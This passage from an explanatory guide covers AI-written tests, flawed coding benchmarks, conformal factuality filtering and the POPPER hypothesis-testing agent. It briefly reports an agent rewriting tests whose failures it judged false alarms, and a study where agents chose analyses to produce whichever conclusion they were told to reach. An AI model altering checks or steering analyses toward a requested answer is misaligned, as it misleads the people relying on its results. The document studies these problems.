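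The low rejection rate is a poor measure of how often the agent raises false alarms, because in the bug hunt another AI agent had discarded failures it judged false, and the researchers then read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. In a separate run, two of the researchers examined 30 failures chosen at random from 627 and judged only nine to be real. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere between 17% and 48%. When a test written by an AI system fails, the test itself may therefore be at fault most of the time.

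Maaz and colleagues found a higher share, 28 valid bugs among 50 sampled reports, but their agent had already rewritten tests whose failures it considered false alarms. They estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug, assuming the same share of all 984 reports is valid. That's probably too low, because they drew the 50 from the 80% of reports an LLM had ranked highest. If every report in the bottom fifth were invalid, the cost would be about $12.40, which is still cheap.

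Sometimes a test fails because the tester and the developers disagree about what the code is supposed to do. One test assumed that a Python function that calculates the date of Easter would always return a Sunday. It returned other days for the Julian calendar, and the maintainers said this was intended, though they agreed it was confusing. A test can't settle such a disagreement without evidence of what the function is for.

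Of the 180 bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported, 156 produced a wrong result without crashing or hanging. For example, a text replacement function in the database ArangoDB returned a null value instead of empty text. A *fuzzer*, a tool that runs a program on many inputs and usually checks for crashes, would miss this. But fuzzers find other faults. On two compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent found four, with none in common.

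A test can also miss a fault because it leaves out the inputs that reveal it. The agent's PostgreSQL test with the tied rows discarded any query the database rejected, so it could not detect when the database wrongly rejected a valid one. The agent also reported a failure in the machine-learning library PyTorch but saved a test that no longer generated the inputs that had caused it. Anyone who reran only the saved test would see it pass. People who rely on such tests should also keep a record of the original failure and ask for a list of excluded inputs.

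### A rule taken from the code can repeat its mistake

Maaz and colleagues told their agent to test only what the code claims to do, as shown by its comments, its documentation and the way other code uses it. This prevents some false alarms, but it works badly if the same LLM wrote both the code and the comments. For example, if the sorting function came with the comment "Returns the distinct numbers in ascending order", an agent that took its rule from the comment would check for the behaviour that the user didn't want and find no fault.

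Shukla and colleagues compared tests based on the code with tests based on what the user had asked for, using 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One testing agent saw only the code. The other first read the requirements and wrote down rules the application should follow, then opened the code to look for inputs that might break them. A separate copy of Claude Opus 5 reviewed the failing tests without knowing which agent had written them.

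The reviewer counted 169 distinct candidate bugs. Both agents found 70 of them, the agent that started from the requirements found another 56, and the agent that saw only the code found another 43. The bugs that only the requirements agent found were more often errors in calculation or state, such as an order that moves to an impossible stage. Almost half of the bugs that only the code agent found involved malformed or oversized inputs.

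The reviewer was the same model as the testers, so it could have missed the same mistakes. Starting from the requirements also didn't always work better. In an earlier trial, an agent that could use only rules it had written before seeing the code found fewer bugs than one that worked from the code alone. Because the two methods found few of the same bugs, it makes sense to use both, and to take at least some rules from the original request.

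### Wrong code that passes a fixed set of tests

Often nobody looks for a counterexample, and the code is accepted if it passes a fixed set of tests. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard benchmark for AI coding, works this way. It has 500 tasks based on problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system writes a change to the project's code, called a patch, without seeing the tests, and the patch counts as correct if the tests pass.

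The developers who fixed the original problems wrote those tests to check their own fixes, so the tests may miss a faulty fix that works differently. In one task, a geometry library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. An AI system's patch removed the false report by making the library skip the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. The tests passed, but the library would now accept a point that it should reject.

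This example comes from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), which examined patches from three AI coding tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed.

They then had an LLM write tests on which an AI system's patch and the developers' patch would behave differently. The LLM found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. The problem report may allow both behaviours, in which case the difference isn't an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that counting them as correct had raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

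*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used stronger tests and found a larger problem. Of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked AI coding agents, the stronger tests rejected 2,184, or 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

Some of those rejections may be debatable. One task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The original tests used only a text password. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password stored as a number, and 25 patches failed because they didn't convert it to text. The developers' patch does convert it, and without that conversion a website whose password is stored as a number would break. But the problem report, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, covers only the new way of passing the password, so a critic could object that the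 new test checks for something nobody requested.

### Correct code that fails

Many of SWE-bench Verified's tests include requirements like that. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks.

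In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A programmer who solved the problem but picked another name would fail before the tests had checked anything. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things the description left out. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems at once, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

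OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and flawed tests are one cause of failure, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

Passing a flawed test can be suspicious too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One task's tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the option from the project's release notes. Such a pass is better evidence that the model had seen the answer than that it could work it out.

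OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers, in a separate review, judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so more may be broken. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes an independent audit of the whole benchmark, which estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable.

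Some of the broken 30% have tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions through, rather than tests that fail correct code. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, whereas the AI agents gave it in 4.1%. The best models now pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks must be both broken and passed.

Both kinds of error arise largely because developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, but the benchmarks apply them to every possible change. A test tied to the details of one solution can reject a correct alternative, and it may never try the input on which a wrong alternative fails.

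### Testing the tests with broken programs

A user can check how good a set of tests is before relying on it by running the tests on *mutants*, which are deliberately broken copies of a working program. The share of mutants that fail the tests is the *mutation score*, which estimates the tests' average severity.

The table applies this to a correct sorting function and three sets of tests: the user's original examples, a property-based test that checks only the order, and one that also counts the numbers. Both property-based tests use the same generator, which makes short lists that often contain repeats and negative numbers.

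| Mutant | Three examples | Order only | Order and count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops repeated numbers | missed | missed | caught |
| Leaves out the largest number | caught | missed | caught |
| Returns the list unsorted | caught | caught | caught |
| Ignores minus signs when sorting | caught | caught | caught |
| Stops sorting above 10,000 numbers | missed | missed | missed |
| Mutation score | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

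The three examples do better than hundreds of generated lists checked against a weak rule. With a better rule, property-based testing can catch many more mutants per test. Shukla and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ravi and Coblenz of 40 Python projects, in which each property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as the average ordinary test. The last mutant in the table escapes even the best rule because the generator never makes a long enough list, so the user now knows to add longer lists.

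Traditional tools make mutants with small mechanical changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. Yu and colleagues had an LLM write subtler mutants, which were patches that looked reasonable and passed the existing tests but contained a mistake. For every mutant that still passed, an LLM wrote a new test to catch it. These tests, along with others for lines of code that the existing tests had never run, strengthened the test suites for 50.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

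Some mutants are correct, such as a function that sorts by a different method. If a test rejects one, the test is too strict. Yu and colleagues had three LLMs vote on whether each mutant behaved the same as the developers' patch, and relaxed any test that rejected a mutant judged equivalent. Testers who run correct alternatives as well as broken ones can estimate how often a test rejects correct code and how often it accepts broken code. A single correct patch without a function called `get_annotation` would have revealed the problem that OpenAI's engineers found.

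The program that compares outputs, called the checker, also needs to be tested. Before Shi and colleagues' agent tries to break any code, it tests its own checker with wrong answers that look right and right answers in an unusual form. It also tests the part that decides which inputs are valid. A human expert had to write or repair these tools in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

A high mutation score is reassuring only if the mutants resemble mistakes the code's author is likely to make. If one LLM writes the function, the tests and the mutants, the mutants may not include its own misunderstanding of the task. For example, an LLM that wrongly treats removing repeats as part of sorting won't generate a mutant that removes them as a bug. The user can add a few mutants of her own, starting with mistakes she has seen in similar code.

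## Can a rejection threshold guarantee an error rate?

A rejection threshold can guarantee an average error rate, but only for outputs like the ones used to set it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a way to do this for text, called *conformal factuality*. A program splits an output into claims, gives each one a confidence score and deletes those that score below a threshold. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and calculates the threshold from a *calibration set* of past outputs whose claims people have labelled true or false. An output counts as an error if any false claim remains in it.

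### From scores to a threshold

Suppose a company uses an AI system to write short profiles of its suppliers, and staff have checked every claim in 99 of them. One profile makes five claims:

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Founded in 1998 | 0.96 | yes |
| Based in Leeds | 0.91 | yes |
| Employs 400 people | 0.74 | no |
| Makes bicycle parts | 0.70 | yes |
| Won an export award in 2019 | 0.35 | no |

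The scores could come from asking a model how confident it is in each claim, or from generating more profiles of the same firm and counting how many repeat the claim. With scores to two decimal places, the lowest threshold that removes both false claims is 0.75, which also removes the true claim about bicycle parts. A profile with no false claims needs no deletions, so its threshold is zero.

The company finds this threshold for each of the 99 profiles and sorts them from lowest to highest. With *n* outputs in the calibration set and an acceptable error rate of α, it uses the threshold at this rank, rounded up to a whole number:

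**⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉**

With *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th threshold is 0.83, the company deletes every claim that scores below 0.83 from each new profile.

A new profile also has a lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims, but that threshold is unknown because nobody has checked the claims. If the new profile is like the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the sorted list. In 90 of those places it is no higher than 0.83, so deleting the claims below 0.83 has a 90% chance of removing every false claim.

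The guarantee holds even for random scores, which Mohri and Hashimoto included as a baseline, but with bad scores the user loses more true claims. Scoring claims by how often the model repeats them, for example, gives the top score to an error that the model makes every time. If more than 10% of the calibration outputs contain such an error, the company can meet its target only by deleting every claim, unless it uses a second score to break ties.

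A stricter target needs a larger calibration set. With eight profiles and α = 0.1, the rank would be nine, but there are only eight thresholds, so the company would again have to delete every claim. Guaranteeing an error rate of 1% takes at least 99 labelled outputs, and 0.1% takes at least 999.

### What the 90% covers

The 90% is an average over new outputs and over the calibration sets the company might have drawn. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. Mohri and Hashimoto split each of their sets of 50 outputs in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of test outputs without a false claim varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because each test half had only 25 outputs. With 99 profiles the variation is smaller, but about 6% of possible calibration sets would still give a threshold that works less than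 85% of the time.

Like a benchmark score, the average can also hide differences between topics. Suppose 80% of the suppliers are well-known firms, and 95% of their profiles have no false claims after the deletions. If the figure for obscure firms is only 70%, the company still reaches 90% overall.

The guarantee also doesn't require the output to be useful. An empty profile contains no false claims, so a system that deletes every claim meets any target. A system that returned an empty profile 90% of the time and a false one the other 10% would meet a 10% target, even though every non-empty profile would be wrong. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures how many outputs keep at least one claim, and how many of those contain no false claims. If 50 of 100 profiles are empty and ten of the others contain a false claim, the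 official error rate is 10%, but the rate among non-empty profiles is 20%.

An output can keep some of its content and still not give the user what they need. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 listed four people called John Estes: a blues guitarist, a politician, an American football player and a screenwriter. Only the guitarist was left after the deletions, so someone who wanted the football player would have received correct information about a different person.

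The guarantee also depends on the labels, because "false" means whatever the labeller counted as false. Chen and colleagues, for example, used the small model GPT-5-nano to label claims, after comparing its labels with human ones. In addition, a model usually rewrites the surviving claims as connected prose, and Mohri and Hashimoto have to assume that it adds and removes nothing. A user can avoid relying on this assumption by asking for the surviving claims as a list.

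### How much content survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 prompts each from three sets: biographies, questions people had typed into Google, and competition mathematics. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. Their main score for each claim was the number of times it appeared in five further answers.

About 25% of the biographies had no false claims to begin with. Deleting around half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On the other two sets, around 75% of GPT-4's answers started with no false claims. Raising that by about 15 percentage points required deleting roughly a quarter of the claims in answers to the search questions and a tenth of those in the mathematics answers. A more accurate model would need fewer deletions to reach the same target, so these figures probably overstate how many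 claims current models would lose.

Scoring claims with a larger model doesn't reliably keep more of the true ones. Chen and colleagues found that larger Llama models kept more true claims, but larger Qwen3 models did worse. A small program trained only to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat the language models on biographies, with far less computation. At high targets, every method kept few of the true claims.

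Deleting claims works best when each one can stand alone, but steps in a chain of reasoning rarely can. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 has to find two missing coordinates on a straight line. The model works out the slope in two ways, then continues, "Setting these equal gives…" Mohri and Hashimoto's method deletes the second slope but keeps the sentence that refers to it, so a reader can't follow the argument even though every remaining step is true.

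Rubin-Toles and colleagues set a stricter standard, *coherent factuality*, under which each step must follow from the problem, known facts and the steps before it. They had GPT-4o map which steps depend on which. Their method keeps a step only if it also keeps everything the step depends on, and they calibrated the threshold on whole arguments instead of separate claims. On the GPT-4 mathematics answers that Mohri and Hashimoto collected, 90% of the filtered arguments met the standard while keeping close to 80% of the steps. When 85% met the standard, the filtered arguments kept nearly 90% of the steps. The older method missed its targets under this standard.

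Even then, a coherent argument could stop before reaching the final answer. With a 10% error target, only 64% of the error-free arguments contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the older method. GPT-4o also struggled to map long arguments, where a reader would most want help.

The researchers also gave the surviving steps back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. At the 10% target, this reduced the error rate from 28% to about 11%, compared with about 17% when the model started from steps kept by the older method. This is a sensible way to recover an answer, but the original guarantee doesn't cover the completed argument because it contains new steps.

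### When new outputs are different

The ranking argument assumes that the new output and the calibration outputs are *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Coming last is then no clue to how many mistakes an output contains. If the company picks 100 profiles at random from the same pile and leaves one unchecked, all 100 are exchangeable.

Suppose the company calibrates on British suppliers and then starts buying from small firms in Vietnam, about which the model knows less. False claims in the new profiles may score higher than those in the old ones did. If every new profile has at least one false claim scoring above 0.83, every one will still contain an error after the deletions. People who have come to trust a system on familiar questions may cause the same problem by asking it harder ones. The company would have to check a sample of the new profiles to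 notice the errors, because the filtered profiles look the same as before.

Chen and colleagues tested this guarantee on answers based on retrieved documents, using biographies, mathematics and search questions. They gave the models enough reference material to answer each question, so poor retrieval could not explain the errors. In one experiment, they filtered answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a threshold calibrated on Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 labelled GPT-4 examples. The share of outputs without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was largest on mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target but deleted many more true claims, and their results also changed when the researchers switched models.

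Another experiment replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in biographies with false ones that GPT-5-nano had written to look like plausible mistakes. As the proportion rose, the share of outputs without false claims fell sharply, to below the target. This is a harsh test, since few users will encounter outputs in which half of the true claims have been replaced with convincing false ones. It shows how the guarantee fails when errors become more common or more convincing, but not how often that happens in practice.

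The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed two settings that companies often adjust when they run a model: the numerical precision of its calculations, which they can lower to save memory, and the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable words.

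The researchers studied *conformal prediction*, the general technique behind conformal factuality. For a multiple-choice question, it returns a set of options that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, here 90%. They tested eight small models at three levels of precision and four temperatures, for 12 combinations of settings. They calibrated with each combination in turn, but always used the lowest precision and temperature after calibration. The table shows how often the set contained the right answer, averaged over the eight models.

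| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over the other 11 combinations | Worst of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing phone commands) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The figure on MMLU-Pro probably dropped because a low temperature pushes probabilities towards zero and one. When the model is wrong, it gives the right answer a much lower probability than it would at a higher temperature, so a threshold calibrated at the higher temperature will exclude that answer. On DBpedia-14, however, mismatched settings raised the figure for one model from 90.8% to 94.6%. Because the effect can go in either direction, a company can't correct for changed settings by adding a fixed safety margin.

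Doula and Mühlhäuser did not test claim deletion, so their percentages don't apply to it, but it probably has the same weakness. Mohri and Hashimoto generated their five comparison answers at a temperature of 1. At a lower temperature, the five answers would tend to agree more, so false claims would score higher and more of them would pass the old threshold. Anyone who uses a model through an online service may not know that its settings have changed.

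### What it costs to restore the guarantee

The most direct response is to recalibrate whenever the task, the model or its settings change. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing a quarter of the true claims in the test biographies with false ones and adding false claims to the calibration set as well. When they added false claims at a rate of 10%, the filtered outputs still fell far short of the target. At 25%, the outputs met the target, but many more of them were empty. The scores did not separate the planted claims from true ones well enough, so the threshold had to rise until it removed both. Recalibration also requires people to label the new calibration set.

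If a company knows which settings might be in use but not which one is, it can calibrate for each of them and always apply the strictest threshold. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, this nearly always restored the 90%. On MMLU-Pro the average set grew only from 7.1 to 7.5 options, though sets that large were already of little use because the questions have at most ten options. For one model on DBpedia-14, the average set grew much more, from 3.5 to 6.0 of the 14 topics. A more elaborate method that tried to infer the settings produced sets averaging 10.8 topics for the same model. A set containing all 14 topics would always include the right one, but it would be as useless as a profile with every claim deleted.

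Another response is to set different thresholds for different types of prompt, so that good results on easy questions can't offset failures on hard ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) does this for sets of sampled answers that should include at least one correct answer. In a simulation with ten levels of difficulty, a single threshold produced error rates above the 10% target on hard prompts and below it on easy ones. The paper's variable threshold kept the error rate close to the target at every level by accepting more candidate answers on hard prompts and fewer on easy ones.

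With claim deletion, the equivalent would be to delete more claims on hard topics. That seems right, because the model is weakest there, but it may leave users with little on the topics where they most need help. The method also needs more data. Ye and colleagues used 10,000 calibration prompts in the simulation. If the supplier company divided its 99 profiles into ten types, most types would have ten profiles. The formula would then give rank ten, so a single unusual profile would set the threshold for its whole type. Adding more types would still not produce a guarantee for each individual prompt, which Ye and colleagues point out is impossible without further assumptions.

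A user who needs to keep more of the content can accept a higher error rate instead. According to Rubin-Toles and colleagues, a 2024 method by John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès lowers the guaranteed level so that the output stays complete. For example, the supplier company might keep most of a profile with a guarantee of 70% instead of 90%. That is useful if someone will check the profile anyway and sees the lower figure beside it.

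The last option is to abstain openly instead of deleting claims. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) object that deletion often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful. Their system generates several complete answers, multiplies the scores of the claims in each one, and returns an answer whose product clears a calibrated threshold, or abstains if none does. They report that this gave more useful answers on biographies and mathematics than deletion did with the same statistical guarantee.

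The user gets a coherent answer or a clear refusal, but one doubtful claim can make the system withhold the whole answer, including the claims that were true. Long answers are more likely to be rejected, because ten claims that each score 0.95 have a product of only 0.60. The system also has to generate more text for each question. Because an abstention counts as correct, the guaranteed error rate means little unless the user also knows how often the system abstains.

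## Can an AI system be relied on to refute a claim?

An AI system can look for evidence against a claim much faster than a person can, but it may reject true claims, miss false ones, or test something other than the claim. How far to rely on it depends partly on how it reaches its verdict. Some systems run statistical tests on data, while others, known as verifier models, read the claim and judge it.

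*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a testing system named after the philosopher Karl Popper. It is designed for claims that are too broad to test directly, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". Interleukin-2 is a protein that immune cells use to signal to each other. POPPER divides the work between several agents, which are LLMs that can use tools and work through a task in steps.

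A design agent reads the claim and a description of the available data, then proposes a test of something measurable, such as whether ZAP70 is more active in tissues where genes linked to interleukin-2 are also more active. It also states a *null hypothesis*, in this case that no such link exists. Another LLM, the relevance checker, scores the test's relevance to the claim and discards weak proposals. An execution agent then writes and runs the analysis. POPPER combines the result with those of earlier tests and accepts the claim once the total evidence against the null hypothesis reaches a preset threshold. Until then, the design agent keeps proposing tests, up to a maximum of three or five.

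### Combining the results of several tests

Each analysis produces a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but p-values are hard to combine. Multiplying ten p-values of 0.5 gives about 0.001, which looks like strong evidence, even though 0.5 is an ordinary result when the null hypothesis is true. Stopping early is also a problem, because an analyst who keeps collecting data until the p-value falls below a threshold will eventually get there by chance (*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, 2026).

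POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value works like the payout on a £1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, even if she bets all her winnings again in the same way and stops whenever she likes. Her chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is then at most one in 20. In general, the threshold is 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. E-values can be multiplied when they are independent, as *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes, or when each one remains a fair bet given the earlier results.

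Huang and colleagues use this conversion, where κ is a constant between 0 and 1:

**e = κ × p^(κ − 1)**

Their worked example gives an e-value of 0.5 for a p-value of 1, so κ is 0.5 and the formula becomes e = 0.5/√p. Three tests with p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05 give e-values of 5, 2.5 and 2.24. The product of these e-values is about 28, which exceeds the threshold of 20 for α = 0.05. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20, which is much stricter than the usual 0.05. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1 and reduces the product.

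The worked example is the claim about ZAP70:

| What the test looked for | p-value | e-value by the formula | Published running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact between ZAP70's protein and others linked to interleukin-2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlated activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Genetic variants that affect both | none produced | – | – |
| Rare variants in ZAP70 linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

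The three e-values multiply to about 61, twice the published total. The published total would be right if POPPER had treated the missing result as a p-value of 1, which would have halved the product. Both totals are well above 10, the threshold Huang and colleagues used in their experiments (α = 0.1).

### How well POPPER did

The researchers tested POPPER on two collections of hypotheses. DiscoveryBench has 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and biology. The other collection concerns genes that may regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, and comes with 22 tables holding about 85 million records. Its correct answers are approximate and come from a large gene-editing experiment. To create false hypotheses, the researchers shuffled the columns of the data to remove any real relationship between them.

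The table gives the share of false and true hypotheses that each method accepted, averaged over five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The target for false ones was 10%.

| Method | DiscoveryBench: false | true | Interleukin-2: false | true | Interferon-gamma: false | true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 63.8% | 8.2% | 58.0% | 8.5% | 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 89.7% | 30.0% | 71.7% |
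| POPPER with an older way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 74.1% | 26.4% | 80.0% | 17.3% | 65.0% |
| A single agent that writes and runs its own analysis | 7.8% | 38.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

POPPER stayed close to its target on all three sets and still accepted about six in ten true hypotheses, a share known as the test's *power*. The single agent rarely accepted a false hypothesis, but it accepted hardly any of the gene claims.

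Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also tested claims about interleukin-2, using the same data as POPPER, and were not allowed to look up the answers. Their error rates and power were similar to POPPER's, but POPPER finished 9.7 times faster. The comparison of accuracy is weak. It covered only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so one extra mistake would change an error rate by 11 percentage points, and two of the nine participants described themselves as beginners at statistical hypothesis testing.

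### What the error guarantee assumes

The mathematics limits the rate of false acceptances to α only if every test's null hypothesis is true whenever the claim is false. When a test breaks this rule, its p-value can be tiny even though the claim is false, and multiplying e-values then turns this error into apparent evidence for the claim.

Huang and colleagues print a full record of POPPER testing whether the gene GRAP2 regulates interleukin-2. The design agent proposed checking whether the two are correlated across tissues, reasoning that they would not be if GRAP2 had no regulatory role. But two genes active in the same immune cells would be correlated anyway, because some tissues contain more of those cells than others. The relevance checker gave the proposal 0.8 out of 1 and let it through, while noting that correlation doesn't prove causation. The test gave a p-value of 0.031. This claim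 happened to be true, but a false claim about another immune gene could have passed the same test just as easily.

A second problem in the record is that the next analysis POPPER completed used the same table of gene activity. It tested whether tissues without GRAP2 also lack interleukin-2. If GRAP2 and interleukin-2 looked related in that table only by chance, both analyses would tend to detect the relationship, and multiplying their e-values would count the same coincidence twice. The guarantee requires each e-value to be a fair bet given the data already used, which is hard to defend when both analyses use the same data.

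The measured error rates give limited reassurance on either point. Shuffling the columns also removes the correlations that mislead people in real data, such as that between interleukin-2 and a gene that merely correlates with it. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how often POPPER finds relationships in data from which the researchers had removed them.

Even in those conditions, the guarantee depended on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2, although the formula and the limit were unchanged. The relevance checker was also somewhat lenient, rating about 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, compared with 77% for human raters, who had helped write the paper.

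In one false acceptance, the design agent proposed a reasonable test of whether variants near a gene called RAB39A affect immune traits linked to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked at variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The result was highly significant but had no bearing on interleukin-2. Misreading p-values was the most common problem in 128 failed runs, at 35.9%, according to labels mostly assigned by another LLM. Only one run was labeled as containing invented data or results, and none as showing an agent manipulating its analysis to get a significant result.

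Agents can do that when someone asks for a particular answer. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no such link. The agents could decide whom to include and what to adjust for, as long as an epidemiologist could defend their choices. One reported a small association with a p-value of 0.0006, and the other reported none, with a p-value of 0.855. POPPER's formula would turn 0.0006 into an e-value of about 20, twice the limit in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The formula can't distinguish the only analysis an agent tried from the most favourable of many.

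Fa and Culjak want anyone who publishes an AI-assisted analysis to include the best attempt to refute it, since an agent can now produce one at almost no cost. They approve of POPPER but object that it has only reanalysed existing data, whereas showing causation usually takes an experiment. That objection is strong for the gene claims but matters less for a claim about the data themselves, such as which region had the largest fall in sales.

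### When POPPER finds no evidence

POPPER's agents try to refute the null hypothesis, not the claim. If they succeed, the claim has passed a test with a severity of at least 90%, provided the assumptions hold. If they fail, they haven't refuted the claim, because there may have been too little data, the data may have been too noisy, or the agents may have chosen uninformative tests. A pass is therefore much more informative than a fail, as it is in Coston's test of admissions algorithms.

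POPPER's summary for the user hides this difference. POPPER instructs an LLM to report a hypothesis as false whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis, even if the LLM believes the hypothesis is true. At the rates for interleukin-2, POPPER would report 42% of true hypotheses as false. If half of 1,000 hypotheses were true, it would report 669 as false, and 210 of those (31%) would be true. It would be accurate to label all 669 "not established by these tests".

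To refute the claim itself, the design agent would need to find something the claim rules out. For example, if GRAP2 were necessary for producing interleukin-2, a tissue that made interleukin-2 without any GRAP2 would be a counterexample. POPPER proposed looking for such tissues, but the claim was only that GRAP2 regulates interleukin-2, and a gene can regulate a protein without being necessary for it. Many scientific claims are too loose for a single observation to contradict them. A user who wants a refutation has to make the claim more precise first, for instance by stating how large an effect it predicts. A study precise enough to exclude an effect of that size would then count against the claim.

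Most of the hypotheses POPPER accepts can be false when few of those tested are true. If only 100 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, POPPER would accept 58 of them and about 74 of the 900 false ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn against treating every accepted hypothesis as a discovery to act on. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-values to limit the share of false hypotheses among those accepted when many are tested together.

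### Do models look for evidence against their own guesses?

Models can state, when asked, what would refute their research proposals, but they don't necessarily look for that evidence. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

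Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, but she learns little because the triple fits both her guess and the real rule. If she instead tries 1, 2, 3, which her guess rules out, the answer is also yes, so she knows her guess is wrong. People who test mainly triples that fit their guess show *confirmation bias*. In Wason's study, participants whose first announced rule was correct had tried 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the rest.

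Jhaveri and colleagues wrote new sets of rules and gave each model 45 turns per rule. In each turn, the model stated a guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the rule. They tested eight models, three of them both with and without written reasoning before each answer, for 11 versions in total. On average, every version proposed more triples that fitted its guess than triples that broke it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful, found 73% of the rules and tried 0.66 triples that broke its guess for every one that fitted. Qwen3-32B with reasoning tried only 0.14.

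The versions that tried more guess-breaking triples tended to find more rules, but that doesn't establish that testing this way caused their success. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B found 41% of the rules instead of 33%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Two remedies borrowed from psychology give better evidence. One tells the model to take a property of its last triple and try the opposite. The other asks it to find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't, so a triple outside the first rule becomes an example of the second.

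| | Rules found, six versions with reasoning | Guess-breaking triples per fitting one | Rules found, five versions without reasoning | Guess-breaking triples per fitting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
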